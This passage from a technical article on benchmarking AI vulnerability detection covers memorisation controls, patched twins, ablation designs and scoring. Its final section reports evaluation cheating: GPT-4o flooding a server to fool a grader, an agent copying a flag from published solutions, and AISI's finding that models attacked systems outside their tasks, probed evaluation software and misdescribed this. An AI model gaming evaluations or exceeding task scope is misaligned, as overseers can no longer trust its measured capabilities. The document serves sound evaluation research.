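Newer models seem to cope well with neutral changes to code but less well with misleading ones. *RustMizan* (2026), a benchmark of 42 published flaws in Rust programs, tested four models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its software renames variables, reformats code and rewrites loops, then rejects any version that no longer compiles. These changes revealed no clear sign of memorisation in how well the models located the flawed lines, although the logs showed one model recalling CVE numbers outright.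 Misleading comments and names reduced the average F1 for locating lines by about 27%, equivalent to a fall from 20 to 15.

The RustMizan team also trained some open models on the benchmark's answers to test whether altering the code would expose known memorisation. The models' inflated scores for locating lines fell substantially on the altered code. This makes the lack of a clear sign of memorisation in the four newer models more convincing, although fainter memorisation might be harder to detect.

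Other tests of recent models fit this pattern only partly. *TREAT* (2025) found that, on general coding tasks, changes to code affected GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro much less than models without extended reasoning. Misleading comments caused the largest drop in performance, 20%. But *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI coding tools, found that renaming and fake safety checks misled all seven vulnerability detectors it tested, six language models and one smaller specialised model. The models that did best on unaltered code were not reliably the least affected.

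### Flaws the model has not read about

Renaming can't settle whether a model is answering from memory, so evaluators also look for cases whose answers were not available during training. Each method rules out some ways the model could have obtained the answer, but not all of them.

| Defence | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | Recognition by name | Recognition of the statements |
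| Knowledge store older than the test cases | Retrieval of a case's own report | Answers in the training data |
| Flaws published after the training cutoff | Recall of the report | Familiarity with older code |
| Newly planted flaws | Recall of that flaw | Resemblance to textbook flaws |
| Flaws not yet public | Recall of the report | How many flaws the model missed |

*JavaVulBench* (2026) uses each model's own training cutoff to sort the test CVEs into a "risky" group, published before the cutoff, and a "clean" group, published after it. It reports F1 for all cases and for the clean ones. *PentestEval* (2025), a test of authorised attempts to break into computer systems, makes a similar split and puts undisclosed flaws in the later group. A lower score on the later cases suggests that the model answered some earlier ones from memory, but does not prove it, because the later cases may be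 harder.

A good score is more informative on cases that appeared after the model's training cutoff. *Sifting the Noise* tested an agent that separates real warnings from false alarms on five C/C++ projects, using flaws that appeared 10 to 12 months after the model's known cutoff. The agent reached an F1 of 95.5%, which it can't have achieved by recalling reports of those flaws.

Sorting by cutoff makes it harder to compare models. If one model's training data ends in January and another's in June, their clean groups differ, so a fair comparison can use only flaws published after June. Cases also become unsuitable as newer models are trained on later data. Ullah and colleagues included 15 CVEs from 2023 because their models' training data ended in 2021 or 2022, but a current model may well have been trained on text about all 15. Galea Curmi and Wilde mention LiveCVEBench, which continually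 adds newer flaws to address this problem.

A recent CVE can also concern old code. If someone discovers a flaw today in a function written ten years ago, a new model's training data may include the function and a description of the same mistake in a program that copied it. Using only CVEs published after the training cutoff prevents the model from recalling the report, but not from recalling this earlier material.

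Evaluators who plant their own flaws in a program know exactly what a model should find. Riegler and colleagues put nine flaws into a C program of about 550 lines, along with correct uses of dangerous functions as decoys. But such programs are small, and their flaws may resemble textbook examples. Developers can also tune a system to the planted flaws. Riegler and colleagues revised their scaffold through five versions using the same nine flaws, and they warn against treating its perfect score as a general measure of capability.

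According to Galea Curmi and Wilde, the 2026 benchmark *ZeroDayBench* scores systems on finding and patching 22 critical vulnerabilities. The vulnerabilities are novel, to keep systems from relying on memory. With only 22 cases, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 21 points, so the benchmark can distinguish very different systems but cannot measure a modest gain from one component.

Galea Curmi and Wilde scanned a production codebase whose flaws were not public at the time. Its source code was public, however, and they acknowledge that models may have seen it or related defects in training. Nobody knows how many flaws such a codebase contains, so an evaluator can count confirmed findings but can't calculate the share that a model missed. The flaws also lose their value as test cases once someone reports them and the details become public.

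To measure what each component contributes, the best test cases are usually flaws published after the training cutoff of every model in the comparison. These flaws are real, their answers are known, and new ones appear constantly. Renaming identifiers and cutting off network access take little effort and can be added. A smaller set of newly planted flaws is a useful check, because a system that does well only on the published flaws may be relying on familiar code.

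### Why each vulnerable case needs a safe twin

A test made up entirely of vulnerable code rewards a model for always answering "vulnerable". In a test by Sun and colleagues, Phi-3, given a plain prompt and no retrieved knowledge, flagged all 51 vulnerable Solidity functions and all 51 safe ones. Its verdicts would all have been correct if the test had left out the safe functions.

The most demanding safe twin is the same code after the fix. For the invoice function, it might look like this:

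```python
import os

def read_invoice(filename):
    folder = os.path.realpath("invoices")
    path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(folder, filename))
    if os.path.commonpath([folder, path]) != folder:
        raise ValueError("not an invoice")
    return open(path).read()
```

The patched version works out which file the name refers to and rejects anything outside the invoice folder. A model that only remembers that this shop had a path traversal flaw will probably flag both versions. To get both right, the model has to notice the check and understand what it does. Ullah and colleagues found that all the models they tested tended to flag patched code as vulnerable.

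Twins also show that some accuracy figures mean little. The four models in the RustMizan test judged 56% to 65% of cases correctly, but a model that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored 55%, because 95 of the 173 program versions are vulnerable.

Evaluators can pair vulnerable and non-vulnerable versions of the same code and count a pair as correct only if the model classifies both versions correctly. A model that always answers "vulnerable" then scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores 25% on average.

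The twin should differ from the vulnerable version as little as possible apart from the flaw. Developers often bundle unrelated changes with a fix, and a model could respond to those instead. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 114 CVEs in vulnerable and patched form, drawn from datasets that try to filter out such mixed updates. A patched version may also contain another, undiscovered flaw, which would make its "safe" label wrong.

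When no suitable patch exists, an evaluator can use a matched twin, which is different code that is safe but otherwise similar to the vulnerable code. For Solidity, Sun and colleagues picked safe functions at random from the same projects, with similar length and complexity. This is a weaker control than a patch, because a model might score well by flagging functions that handle money. *RealVuln* (2026) instead places 120 traps, pieces of safe code that a scanner might wrongly flag, among the real flaws in 26 Python projects. Remembering that a file contains a flaw doesn't help a scanner avoid flagging the safe code in that file.

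Including a patched version of the vulnerable code doesn't fully prevent a model from answering from memory, because the public record of a fix usually shows the code before and after. A model that has memorised this record can label both versions correctly. The evaluator can make this harder by writing a new fix, or by leaving the function unchanged and changing its caller, for instance from the `download` page to the nightly job. A model that judges `read_invoice` from memory will then get one of the two versions wrong.

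## Setting up runs that differ in one component at a time

Once the test cases are ready, the evaluator runs the model on all of them under several configurations, called arms, and compares the scores. The choice of arms affects what the evaluator can learn, because the gain from one component can depend on which others are present.

### Adding, removing and crossing components

An evaluator can start from the bare model and add one component, or start from the full system and remove one, which researchers call an ablation. A crossed design runs every combination of the components. Adding and removing cost less, but they can give very different answers about the same component. Here are some invented scores for one model on 100 flaws:

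| Flaws found | Without caller code | With caller code |
|---|---|---|
| Without retrieved reports | 20 | 25 |
| With retrieved reports | 22 | 50 |

When a team adds one component at a time to the bare model, reports increase the number of flaws found by 2 and caller code increases it by 5. If the team instead removes one component at a time from the full system, the number falls by 25 without reports and by 28 without caller code. Both sets of results are correct, and they differ because the two components interact. The crossed design includes all four scores, so it shows that each component does little without the other.

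Components can also overlap. If reports alone and caller code alone each raised the score from 20 flaws to 40, and both together raised it to 42, removing either one would lower the score by only 2 flaws. A team that relied on this ablation might drop both and fall back to 20.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, describes a variant in which the evaluator adds components one at a time, keeping each one. The order then affects the result. In the table, caller code adds 28 flaws if the reports are already included and 5 if not. According to the guide, even a clean ablation doesn't show that the components are independent or that they would help on another benchmark.

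Real systems show the same disagreement. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, crossed five components of an agent, including tools, memory and an instruction to reason step by step, on tasks outside cybersecurity. One set of runs used a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on questions that require combining several facts. The score was F1, here a measure of how closely the words of an answer match the correct one. The effect of the step-by-step instruction depended on what the agent already had:

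| Starting point | F1 without the instruction | F1 with it |
|---|---|---|
| No other components | 0.047 | 0.099 |
| Tools only | 0.284 | 0.217 |
| All four other components | 0.142 | 0.210 |

An evaluator could conclude from these runs that the instruction helps or that it hurts, depending on the starting point. The scores come from one pass over 100 questions, so chance may explain part of the reversal.

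### LLM4Vuln as a worked example

LLM4Vuln, the framework that the formula for R comes from, applies a crossed design to vulnerability detection. Sun and colleagues built its dataset, UniVul, which has separate test cases and knowledge stores for three groups of programming languages.

| Language | Vulnerable functions | Safe functions | Knowledge store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solidity | 51 | 51 | 1,013 audit reports from 251 projects |
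| Java | 46 | 46 | 77 CWE types, each with 10 generated reports |
| C/C++ | 50 | 50 | 86 CWE types, each with 10 generated reports |
| Total | 147 | 147 | |

Every model judges every function under each combination of three settings:

- Knowledge: none, the original text of a past report, or a summary of its root cause.
- Context: none, or additional functions related to the target code.
- Prompt: a plain request, or a chain-of-thought prompt that suggests summarising what the code does, looking for errors and then deciding.

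This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 arms, so with 294 functions each model faces 3,528 scenarios. Each model gives more answers than that because the search returns the three closest matches and the model judges the code once with each. If the model answers once per function in the arms without knowledge, the total is 294 × (1 + 3 + 3) × 4 = 8,232 answers per model.

The current version tests three conventional models (GPT-4.1, Phi-3 and Llama-3) and three reasoning models (o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B). Much stronger models have since replaced all six, but the same design would work for their successors.

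Testing every combination of settings lets an evaluator see whether the effect of one component holds when the others change. For Solidity, this design gives 36 comparisons between runs with and without context, six for each model, covering every combination of knowledge and prompt. Adding context increased the number of flaws found in 22 comparisons and reduced it in 11. An evaluator who only added context to the bare model would have seen just six comparisons, one per model, and might have reached a much more definite conclusion.

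Sun and colleagues collected the context in advance with static analysis, which examines code without running it. If each model had fetched its own context, the results would have reflected search skill as well as reasoning. Suppose two models had to search for code related to `read_invoice`. If one looked up that function's callers and the other looked up `open`, only the first would see the `download` page. If only the first model then found the flaw, the evaluator couldn't tell whether that model reasoned better or just searched better.

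When the evaluator supplies the context in advance, the test doesn't measure whether a model would know what to look for. The evaluator's choice of code also limits every model equally. LLM4Vuln's basic rule is to supply the functions that the target code calls. For `read_invoice`, that rule alone would leave all six models without `download`.

In the summary setting, a second model, GPT-4.1, condenses each past report into a note on what the code was for and a note on what went wrong. It then summarises the purpose of the target code, and the search looks for past code with a similar purpose. When Phi-3 does better in this setting, some of the improvement may come from GPT-4.1's reading of the target code, which helped choose the report. To isolate this effect, an evaluator could add a setting that searches the same notes without using GPT-4.1's summary of the target code.

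Test answers can leak into components other than the knowledge store. In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that writes input files for scientific simulators and has, as one component, a short set of notes drawn from earlier tasks. They found that an early version of the notes contained file names from 13 of the 17 tasks in one test set, and then added an automatic check for such leaks.

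The first version of LLM4Vuln, from January 2024, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mixtral and Code Llama on 75 Solidity vulnerabilities, in 4,950 scenarios. A later version introduced the 294 functions in three groups of languages and tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Phi-3 and Llama-3. For the 2025 version, Sun and colleagues replaced the two OpenAI models with GPT-4.1, added the three reasoning models, and added the generated reports to the Java and C/C++ stores. Results from different versions therefore come from different models and, for Java and C/C++, different retrieved knowledge.

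### Controls that a crossed design still needs

Running every combination of components doesn't guarantee that two arms differ in only one respect. For example, a retrieved report makes the prompt longer, and a model may do worse with a long prompt whatever it contains. An evaluator can measure this effect by adding an arm with irrelevant text of the same length. A report on an unrelated flaw is a stricter control, because it also has the style of a real report and suggests that the code may have a flaw. If closely matched reports help more than unrelated ones, the additional gain comes from their content. LLM4Vuln includes neither control.

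A test of whether prompt length affects scores should add irrelevant text without removing the tools. Over ten repetitions, Liu's small model averaged 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components. To check whether the longer prompt caused the drop, Liu compared agents that had two or four real components with agents that had meaningless padding of the same length. The agents with real components scored 0.198 and 0.177, and those with padding scored 0.031 and 0.024. Liu concluded that length was not the cause. However, the padded agents scored about as low as agents without tools, so the padding seems to have replaced the tools too. A better test would keep the tools and add padding as long as the other four components.

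The instructions should also stay the same when the evaluator adds knowledge, but LLM4Vuln changes them. It instructs the model to judge the code from what it learned in training when there is no retrieval, and from the supplied knowledge when there is. Suppose the search for `read_invoice` returns a report on memory errors. A model that follows the second instruction literally may call the code safe because it has no memory error, even if it noticed the path traversal. Sun and colleagues found that retrieved knowledge made most models call code safe more often, and the change in instructions may be part of the reason. An evaluator could avoid the problem by using one instruction in every arm, such as "judge the code for any flaw; the notes below may or may not be relevant", and leaving the notes empty in the baseline.

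The two LLM4Vuln prompts differ in more than the request to reason step by step. For some models, only the plain prompt tells the model to call functions if it needs more information. Liu's experiment has a larger problem of this kind, because the instructions for using tools included the command for submitting an answer. Agents without tools therefore had no defined way to submit one, which may explain some of their very low scores.

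The wording and position of a component can also affect scores. Liu wrote three versions of the prompts with the same meaning. Tools alone beat the full agent in all three, by 3%, 20% and 13%, but the ranking of the six configurations changed a lot between versions. In a preliminary test, changing the order of two components in the prompt produced a 62% gap between the best and worst scores. An evaluator should therefore keep the order fixed and repeat the most important comparisons with a second wording.

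Token budgets also need to match. A chain-of-thought prompt usually makes a model write more, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation. To check, the evaluator could use the same number of tokens with the plain prompt by asking for several answers and taking the most common verdict. A long report plus extra code could also leave Llama-3 little room to answer, because it can handle only about 8,000 tokens at once, compared with 1 million for GPT-4.1. The evaluator would then be measuring the size of the model's context window rather than the value of the report.

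An equal limit can still favour some components. Liu allowed every agent four steps and acknowledges that planning and memory might show different effects in longer runs. Running the main arms with both a low and a high limit would show whether the limit affects the conclusion.

Finally, the evaluator needs repeated runs to know how much a score varies by chance. In Liu's first pass, adding the step-by-step instruction to tools lowered F1 by 0.067. Over ten repetitions, the average drop was 0.018, well within what chance could produce. A few bad runs can also distort an average. In one test by Ho and colleagues, the bare agent's scores varied widely over three runs, mostly because it once produced an unreadable file that scored zero.

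LLM4Vuln gives little information about this kind of variation. In the arms with knowledge, each function has three answers, but each answer uses a different retrieved report. In the arms without knowledge, every published count is a multiple of three, which suggests that either the team counted one run three times or three runs gave identical results.

### How quickly the runs multiply

Each new component with two settings doubles the number of arms in a crossed design.

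| Components | Add one to the bare model | Add one and remove one | Cross all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 arms | 4 arms | 4 arms |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 5 | 6 | 12 | 32 |
| 7 | 8 | 16 | 128 |

With up to three components, a team that adds each one separately to the bare model and removes each one separately from the full system has already run every combination. With four or more, testing every combination requires additional runs.

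Cost soon becomes a serious obstacle to testing agents on every combination of settings. Combining LLM4Vuln's 12 arms with two scaffolds and two token budgets would give 48 arms. With 100 cases and three repeats, each model would need 14,400 attempts. At $10 an attempt, roughly the average cost of AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit, that would cost $144,000 per model. A control with unrelated reports would add a fourth knowledge setting and raise the total to $192,000.

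More arms also mean more chances of a false result. If an evaluator compares 11 arms with a baseline, and each comparison independently has a 5% chance of showing an effect that isn't there, the chance of at least one false result is about 43%. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends correcting for the number of comparisons. In Liu's experiment, five of six harmful additions passed the usual statistical threshold before such a correction, and four passed after it.

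A partial design runs only a chosen subset of the combinations. Ho and colleagues had four components (retrieval, memory, a tool for checking files, and a check that stopped the agent from finishing with an invalid file) and ran 8 of the 16 combinations, three times each. They used the combinations with an even number of components: none, every pair, and all four. Each component is then present in half of the 24 runs, so they can estimate its average effect by comparing those 12 runs with the other 12. If they had tested only the bare agent and the agent with each single component, 24 runs would have given about five per configuration.

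The saving makes some interactions impossible to tell apart. Suppose an evaluator used this design for retrieved reports, caller code, a chain-of-thought prompt and a search tool. The four arms in which the reports and caller code are both present or both absent are the same four in which the prompt and tool are both present or both absent. If those arms did unusually well, the evaluator couldn't tell which pair was responsible. The design also has no arm with a single component, so the evaluator can't directly measure what the reports alone add to the bare model.

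The planned runs may also leave out the best system. Ho and colleagues had to add a ninth arm for the three-component combination they expected to do best. It scored 0.911 on the tasks they used to compare components, almost the same as the bare agent's 0.910. Their design could not fully separate the effects of the two file checks, because both ran the same checking program.

For vulnerability tests, a sensible compromise is to test every combination of the components most likely to interact, such as retrieved reports and caller code, and vary the others one at a time. An evaluator who doesn't know which components interact could follow Liu, who ran all 32 combinations once and then repeated 16 of them with ten random seeds. The evaluator should use the first pass only to choose which combinations to repeat, because those that score highest in it are often lucky. Tools alone had the highest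 F1 in Liu's first pass, at 0.284, but averaged 0.233 over the ten seeds.

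## Scoring the reasoning and not only the verdict

The simplest way to score an answer is to compare the model's yes or no with the label, but a model can reach the right verdict for a reason unrelated to the flaw. In an example from Lu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly judged a function vulnerable. The function copied text with `strncpy` in a way that let the program read past the end of a block of memory. The model blamed a different call, `sprintf`, and described the use of `strncpy` as good practice. A developer who trusted this report would probably change the `sprintf` call and leave the flaw in place.

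Lu and colleagues tested ten models and found that 30.3% of their correct verdicts rested on wrong reasoning. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* puts the share at about 60% for four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. The figures differ partly because Lu and colleagues only asked whether the model had found the root cause, while the second paper counts as flawed any explanation with a claim that was fabricated or couldn't be confirmed from the supplied code.

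### Requiring the right type of flaw

LLM4Vuln asks each model for a verdict, the single most likely type of flaw, and a reason. Sun and colleagues then sort the answers into five outcomes:

- True positive (TP): the model flags vulnerable code and names the right type of flaw.
- Wrong-type detection (FPt): the model flags vulnerable code but names the wrong type.
- False negative (FN): the model calls vulnerable code safe.
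- False positive (FP): the model flags safe code.
- True negative (TN): the model calls safe code safe.

They calculate precision and recall as follows:

precision = TP / (TP + FP + FPt)

recall = TP / (TP + FN + FPt)

A wrong-type detection lowers both, because the model has reported a flaw that isn't there and missed the one that is.

QwQ-32B's results on Solidity code show how much this matters. In the arm with extra context, a plain prompt and no retrieved knowledge, each of the 51 vulnerable and 51 safe functions counts three times, giving 153 cases of each kind. On the vulnerable cases, the model got 87 right, named the wrong type in 60 and missed 6. On the safe cases, it flagged 141 as vulnerable and cleared 12.

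| | Type must match | Verdict alone |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 87 of 288 (30%) | 147 of 288 (51%) |
| Recall | 87 of 153 (57%) | 147 of 153 (96%) |
| F1 | 39% | 67% |

QwQ-32B had a recall of 96% but also raised 141 false alarms. A program that flagged every function without reading it would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and the same F1 as QwQ-32B, 67%. The verdicts therefore give almost no evidence that the model can tell vulnerable code from safe code. The type matches give some evidence, since naming the right flaw, as the model did in 29 of 51 functions, is harder than labelling a function vulnerable.

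Newer models show a similar gap. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* tested four models on 64 pairs of functions with use-after-free flaws, in which a program uses memory it has already released. The models judged 46% to 60% of the functions correctly, but named the right type of flaw in only 3% to 16% of the vulnerable ones.

Sun and colleagues' formulas penalise naming the wrong vulnerability type more heavily than missing the vulnerability. If QwQ-32B had called the 60 wrong-type cases safe, its recall would have stayed the same and its F1 would have risen from 39% to 46%. Some users would prefer the opposite weighting, because even a mislabelled warning draws attention to flawed code. Publishing all five counts lets readers apply their own weights.

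Naming the right vulnerability type is still weak evidence of reasoning. A model might answer "path traversal" for `read_invoice` without tracing where `filename` comes from, because code that joins a folder name to a file name often has that flaw.

### Judging the vulnerable and fixed versions together

Pairwise accuracy counts only the pairs in which a model judges both versions correctly. In the other pairs, the model flags both versions, clears both, or gets them the wrong way round. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) and *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories* (2025) sort pairs into these four groups.

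Suppose a model ignores the code and flags each version independently with probability p. On average, it flags both versions in p² of pairs and clears both in (1 − p)². It flags only the vulnerable version in p(1 − p) of pairs, and only the patched version in the same share. Subtracting the reversed pairs from the correct ones therefore gives an expected net score of zero, however often the model flags code.

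Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, scored seven models on six sets of pairs. These are results for four of them on the largest set, a sample of 1,000 pairs:

| Model | F1 | Both flagged | Correct | Reversed | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.672 | 0.819 | 0.111 | 0.019 | 0.092 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.667 | 0.530 | 0.254 | 0.037 | 0.217 |
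| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.628 | 0.533 | 0.177 | 0.019 | 0.158 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.590 | 0.443 | 0.207 | 0.112 | 0.095 |

GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 of the seven models, mostly because it flagged nearly everything. Across the 42 combinations of model and test set, F1 correlated at 0.86 with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both versions, but at only 0.16 with the share it got right. The net score also changes how Qwen3-8B compares with Claude Opus 4.8. Qwen3-8B, a small model, got more pairs right, but it also reversed about six times as many.

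Cichoń and Dmitruk also tested 61 smaller open models. Of the 68 models, 37 had net scores too close to zero to distinguish them from a model that ignores the code.

*TREAT* reports that GPT-4.1 got 90.8% of pairs right on PrimeVul, while the seven models tested by Cichoń and Dmitruk got 7% to 18% on the same test set. GPT-4.1 was not one of the seven, so the difference in models may explain part of the gap. But in LLM4Vuln, GPT-4.1 also flagged 96 of 150 safe C/C++ cases when given context, a plain prompt and no retrieved knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with judging over 90% of patched code correctly. Someone would have to run GPT-4.1 under both PrimeVul set-ups to find the cause of the gap.

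A model can judge both versions in a pair correctly for a bad reason, such as treating any code with an extra check as safe. *VulInstruct* (2025) therefore counts a verdict on a vulnerable version as correct only if the explanation also matches the evidence about the flaw. Lu and colleagues also allow for patched versions that contain a second flaw. They accept a "vulnerable" verdict on a patched version if the explanation leaves out the repaired flaw or recognises the fix, which means they also accept some false alarms.

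A model with a low pair score may still have picked up something about the flaw. For six open models, Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. On pairs of similar length, the probe ranked the vulnerable version as riskier 78% of the time, compared with 64% for a classifier based on word frequencies. The models' own verdicts did so in only 50% to 57% of pairs. However, the probe relied on signs of code that patches add, so it may have learned to spot added checks rather than flaws.

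### What a working exploit proves

A crash or a working exploit settles most arguments about whether code is correctly labelled vulnerable. If a request for `../passwords.txt` returns the file, the invented shop is vulnerable, regardless of the model's explanation. But the exploit is weak evidence that the explanation is correct, since an agent may try dozens of inputs until one works and misunderstand why it did.

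Something other than the intended exploit may also produce the effect that the grader checks for. In CVE-Bench, the agent has to exploit a known flaw, and the grader checks for a result such as an unresponsive server. NIST describes a task in which GPT-4o was supposed to send a specially formatted request that would trap the server in an endless loop. Instead, it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader counted the task as solved. An evaluator could catch this by running the same attack on the patched version, where the intended exploit should fail but the flood of data would still work.

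Each test gives credit to some answers that don't deserve it and withholds credit from some that do.

| Test | May wrongly credit | May wrongly reject |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | A model that flags everything | A sound analysis with an unreadable verdict |
| Type match | A guess at a common type | A correct explanation under a related label |
| Both versions correct | A reaction to any added check | A second, real flaw in the patched version |
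| Explanation matches the known cause | A remembered advisory | A different, real flaw in the same code |
| Working exploit | A shortcut to the same effect | Correct reasoning with a faulty attack |

### Using models as graders

Comparing thousands of explanations with known causes by hand is slow, so evaluators usually use another model. In LLM4Vuln, GPT-4.1 receives a description of the real flaw and the tested model's answer, and decides whether they match. Sun and colleagues checked 100 of its decisions in each language group and agreed with it on the type of flaw in 81% of Solidity cases, 98% of Java cases and 97% of C/C++ cases. Solidity may be harder to grade because many of its flaws are mistakes in business logic with no standard name.

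An error rate of 19% could change the QwQ-32B result considerably. GPT-4.1 judged the type in 147 cases, so about 28 of those decisions may be wrong. The true recall would be 39% if all 28 were false matches and 75% if all were false rejections. The errors probably include both kinds and partly cancel out, but the published agreement rate doesn't show how many there are of each.

GPT-4.1, which summarised the reports and renamed the code, was also one of the six tested models, and a grader might favour answers phrased like its own. The arm discussed above shows no obvious sign of this, as GPT-4.1 had the lowest F1 of the six, but checking would require having a model from another developer grade the same answers.

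Other teams report better agreement between graders and experts. Lu and colleagues used GPT-5 as the grader and compared its judgments with those of experts on several hundred explanations. The experts overruled 9% of its rejections and 1.5% of its acceptances. If those rates hold for all the correct verdicts, the share of them that rested on wrong reasoning falls only from 30.3% to about 29%. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, the grader agreed with two security researchers on 48 of 50 findings and wrongly rejected the other two.

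All these graders had a known cause to compare with. Rating the quality of an explanation is harder, even for people. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), two researchers scored 30 explanations from 1 to 5. Their agreement was 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model grader's agreement with their consensus was 0.58, so the human ratings added at least as much uncertainty as the model's.

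A grader that reads only the code and the explanation can repeat the tested model's mistake. In an example from *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, an outdated comment suggests that a function releases a piece of memory. The function doesn't, but the program releases the memory a few lines later and then uses it. The tested model relied on the comment, so it reported the right type of flaw in the wrong place, and the grader relied on the comment too.

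The paper's alternative, VERA, requires the model to fill in a structured record of each memory operation, the path it occurs on and the resulting state. Software then checks most of the record against the code, and a model handles only the questions that require interpretation. According to the paper, VERA catches 87% of the reasoning errors that a model grading ordinary prose misses. The method works better for flaws that can be described as a sequence of states, such as the use of freed memory, than for mistakes in business logic.

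Evaluators also use models to extract a verdict from prose. GPT-4.1 extracted the verdict correctly in all 300 cases that Sun and colleagues checked. Cichoń and Dmitruk compared three such models with a program that reads a required verdict line, and the choice changed the typical pair score by only 0.001. But one of the three models often labelled "not vulnerable" answers as "vulnerable", which cut GPT-5.2's score from 0.111 to 0.064. Another tested model wrote "vulnerable" for both versions in 99% of pairs, although its analysis often supported the opposite verdict. Its score rose from 0.006 to at least 0.16 when a model read the whole answer instead of a program reading only the verdict line.

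Some answers contain no verdict to extract. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, GPT-5.2 left out the verdict line in 19% of its answers. *From Lab to Reality* (2025) reports two scores, one for only the answers with a readable verdict and one that counts the rest as failures. If a model gives a readable verdict in 80 of 100 cases and gets 60 right, it scores 75% and 60%. The first score is closer to measuring the model's reasoning, while the second is closer to what a user would get.

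### Whether the explanation produced the verdict

Even a correct explanation may not be how the model reached its verdict. A model could label code vulnerable because it resembles risky code, then write a plausible justification.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, showed that a model's reasoning can contradict its answer on general reasoning tasks. They had models give the answer first and the reasoning afterwards, then made small changes to the question. In one case, a model correctly answered that three children had 16 balloons in total, but its reasoning added up to 18. The experiment shows that a model can write reasoning that didn't produce its answer. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because reasoning models normally write their reasoning before the answer.

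Evaluators can at least check whether the reasoning supports the verdict. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) uses a model to look for mismatches between the two and explicitly avoids claims about what happened inside the tested model. A consistent explanation could still be a justification that the tested model wrote after reaching its verdict.

Changing the code provides stronger evidence. Suppose a model says that `read_invoice` is vulnerable because a visitor controls `filename`. If the verdict stays the same when the nightly job replaces the `download` page, the visitor's control of the name probably did not decide it. The pair tests make a similar change, and 64 of the 68 models that Cichoń and Dmitruk tested gave both versions the same verdict more often than chance predicts. So for many models, the verdict depends largely on the code that the two versions share, even if the explanation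 mentions a missing check.

Explanations can still be useful for scoring despite this uncertainty. A model that repeatedly names the exact cause of flaws in unfamiliar code can work out those causes, whether it does so before or after settling on a verdict. The uncertainty matters more to someone who wants to use the explanation to predict how the model will judge other code.

### How agents obtained their flags

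Agents leave better evidence than an explanation, because the log shows which commands they ran and what came back. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, used such logs to check whether agents had earned their flags in capture-the-flag tasks. Their method, CTF-ABACUS, works in four steps:

1. Software puts the agent's actions and the responses in order.
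2. A model labels each action with a phase of an attack, such as gathering information or exploitation, and with a technique.
3. Software finds where the flag first appears and when the agent submits it, and a model identifies the first real attack on the target.
4. The flag counts as earned through an attack if it came from the target after that attack. People review flags that first appear in the agent's reasoning.

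Milner and colleagues applied this to 1,435 attempts by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 challenges from four benchmarks. The agents recovered 1,056 flags.

| How the agent got the flag | Share of recovered flags |
|---|---|
| Through an attack visible in the log | 72.9% |
| By working it out in its reasoning, as confirmed by people | 10.9% |
| Without either kind of support | 16.2% |

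Most of the unsupported flags (151 cases) were exposed in the environment, where the agent could read them without an attack. In 17 other cases, the agent produced the flag from memory or looked it up. In one of these, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target, so it found the organisers' published solution and copied the flag from it.

Counting only flags obtained through a visible attack lowered every model's score by 17 to 23 percentage points. It also changed the order of the models, with a correlation of 0.60 between the old and new rankings. The rule is too strict as a measure of reasoning, because about 40% of the flags it excludes are ones that agents had worked out. The share of unsupported flags depended more on the benchmark than on the model, at 9% of recoveries on CTFTiny and 31% on Cybench.

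Two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, graded the logs separately. Milner and colleagues report that the graders found similar overall patterns, but they don't say how often the two agreed on individual attempts. Similar totals could hide many disagreements that cancel out. A check by security researchers is more informative. They judged 92 cases without seeing the graders' conclusions, and agreed with 93.5% of the flags classed as earned through an attack and 86.7% of those classed as obtained without one. About 13% of the labels in the second group may therefore be wrong, though people can't always tell an exploit from a shortcut on very simple challenges either.

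Milner and colleagues also tried a simpler method, searching for keywords in the command that first revealed the flag. It did not work, because it marked as suspicious 28% of the flags earned through an attack and 29% of the unsupported ones. The same command can be legitimate analysis in one attempt and a shortcut in another, so the grader needs to see what came before it.

Other transcript reviews have also found shortcuts, at rates that depend on what they count. NIST found that cheating produced the successful solution in at least 4.8% of logs on its private version of CVE-Bench, mostly through attacks like the flood of random data. The figure for Cybench was 0.3%, which is compatible with the 31% from Milner and colleagues because NIST counted solutions that agents had looked up online, as a share of all attempts, and tested older models.

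In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested tried to cheat in some of the cyber tasks, for example by attacking systems outside the task or probing the evaluation software for the answer. Asking the models about their cheating was unreliable, because they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI uses a model to search the transcripts and has people review them before it publishes capability results. It says that, to its knowledge, no successful cheating remains in those results.

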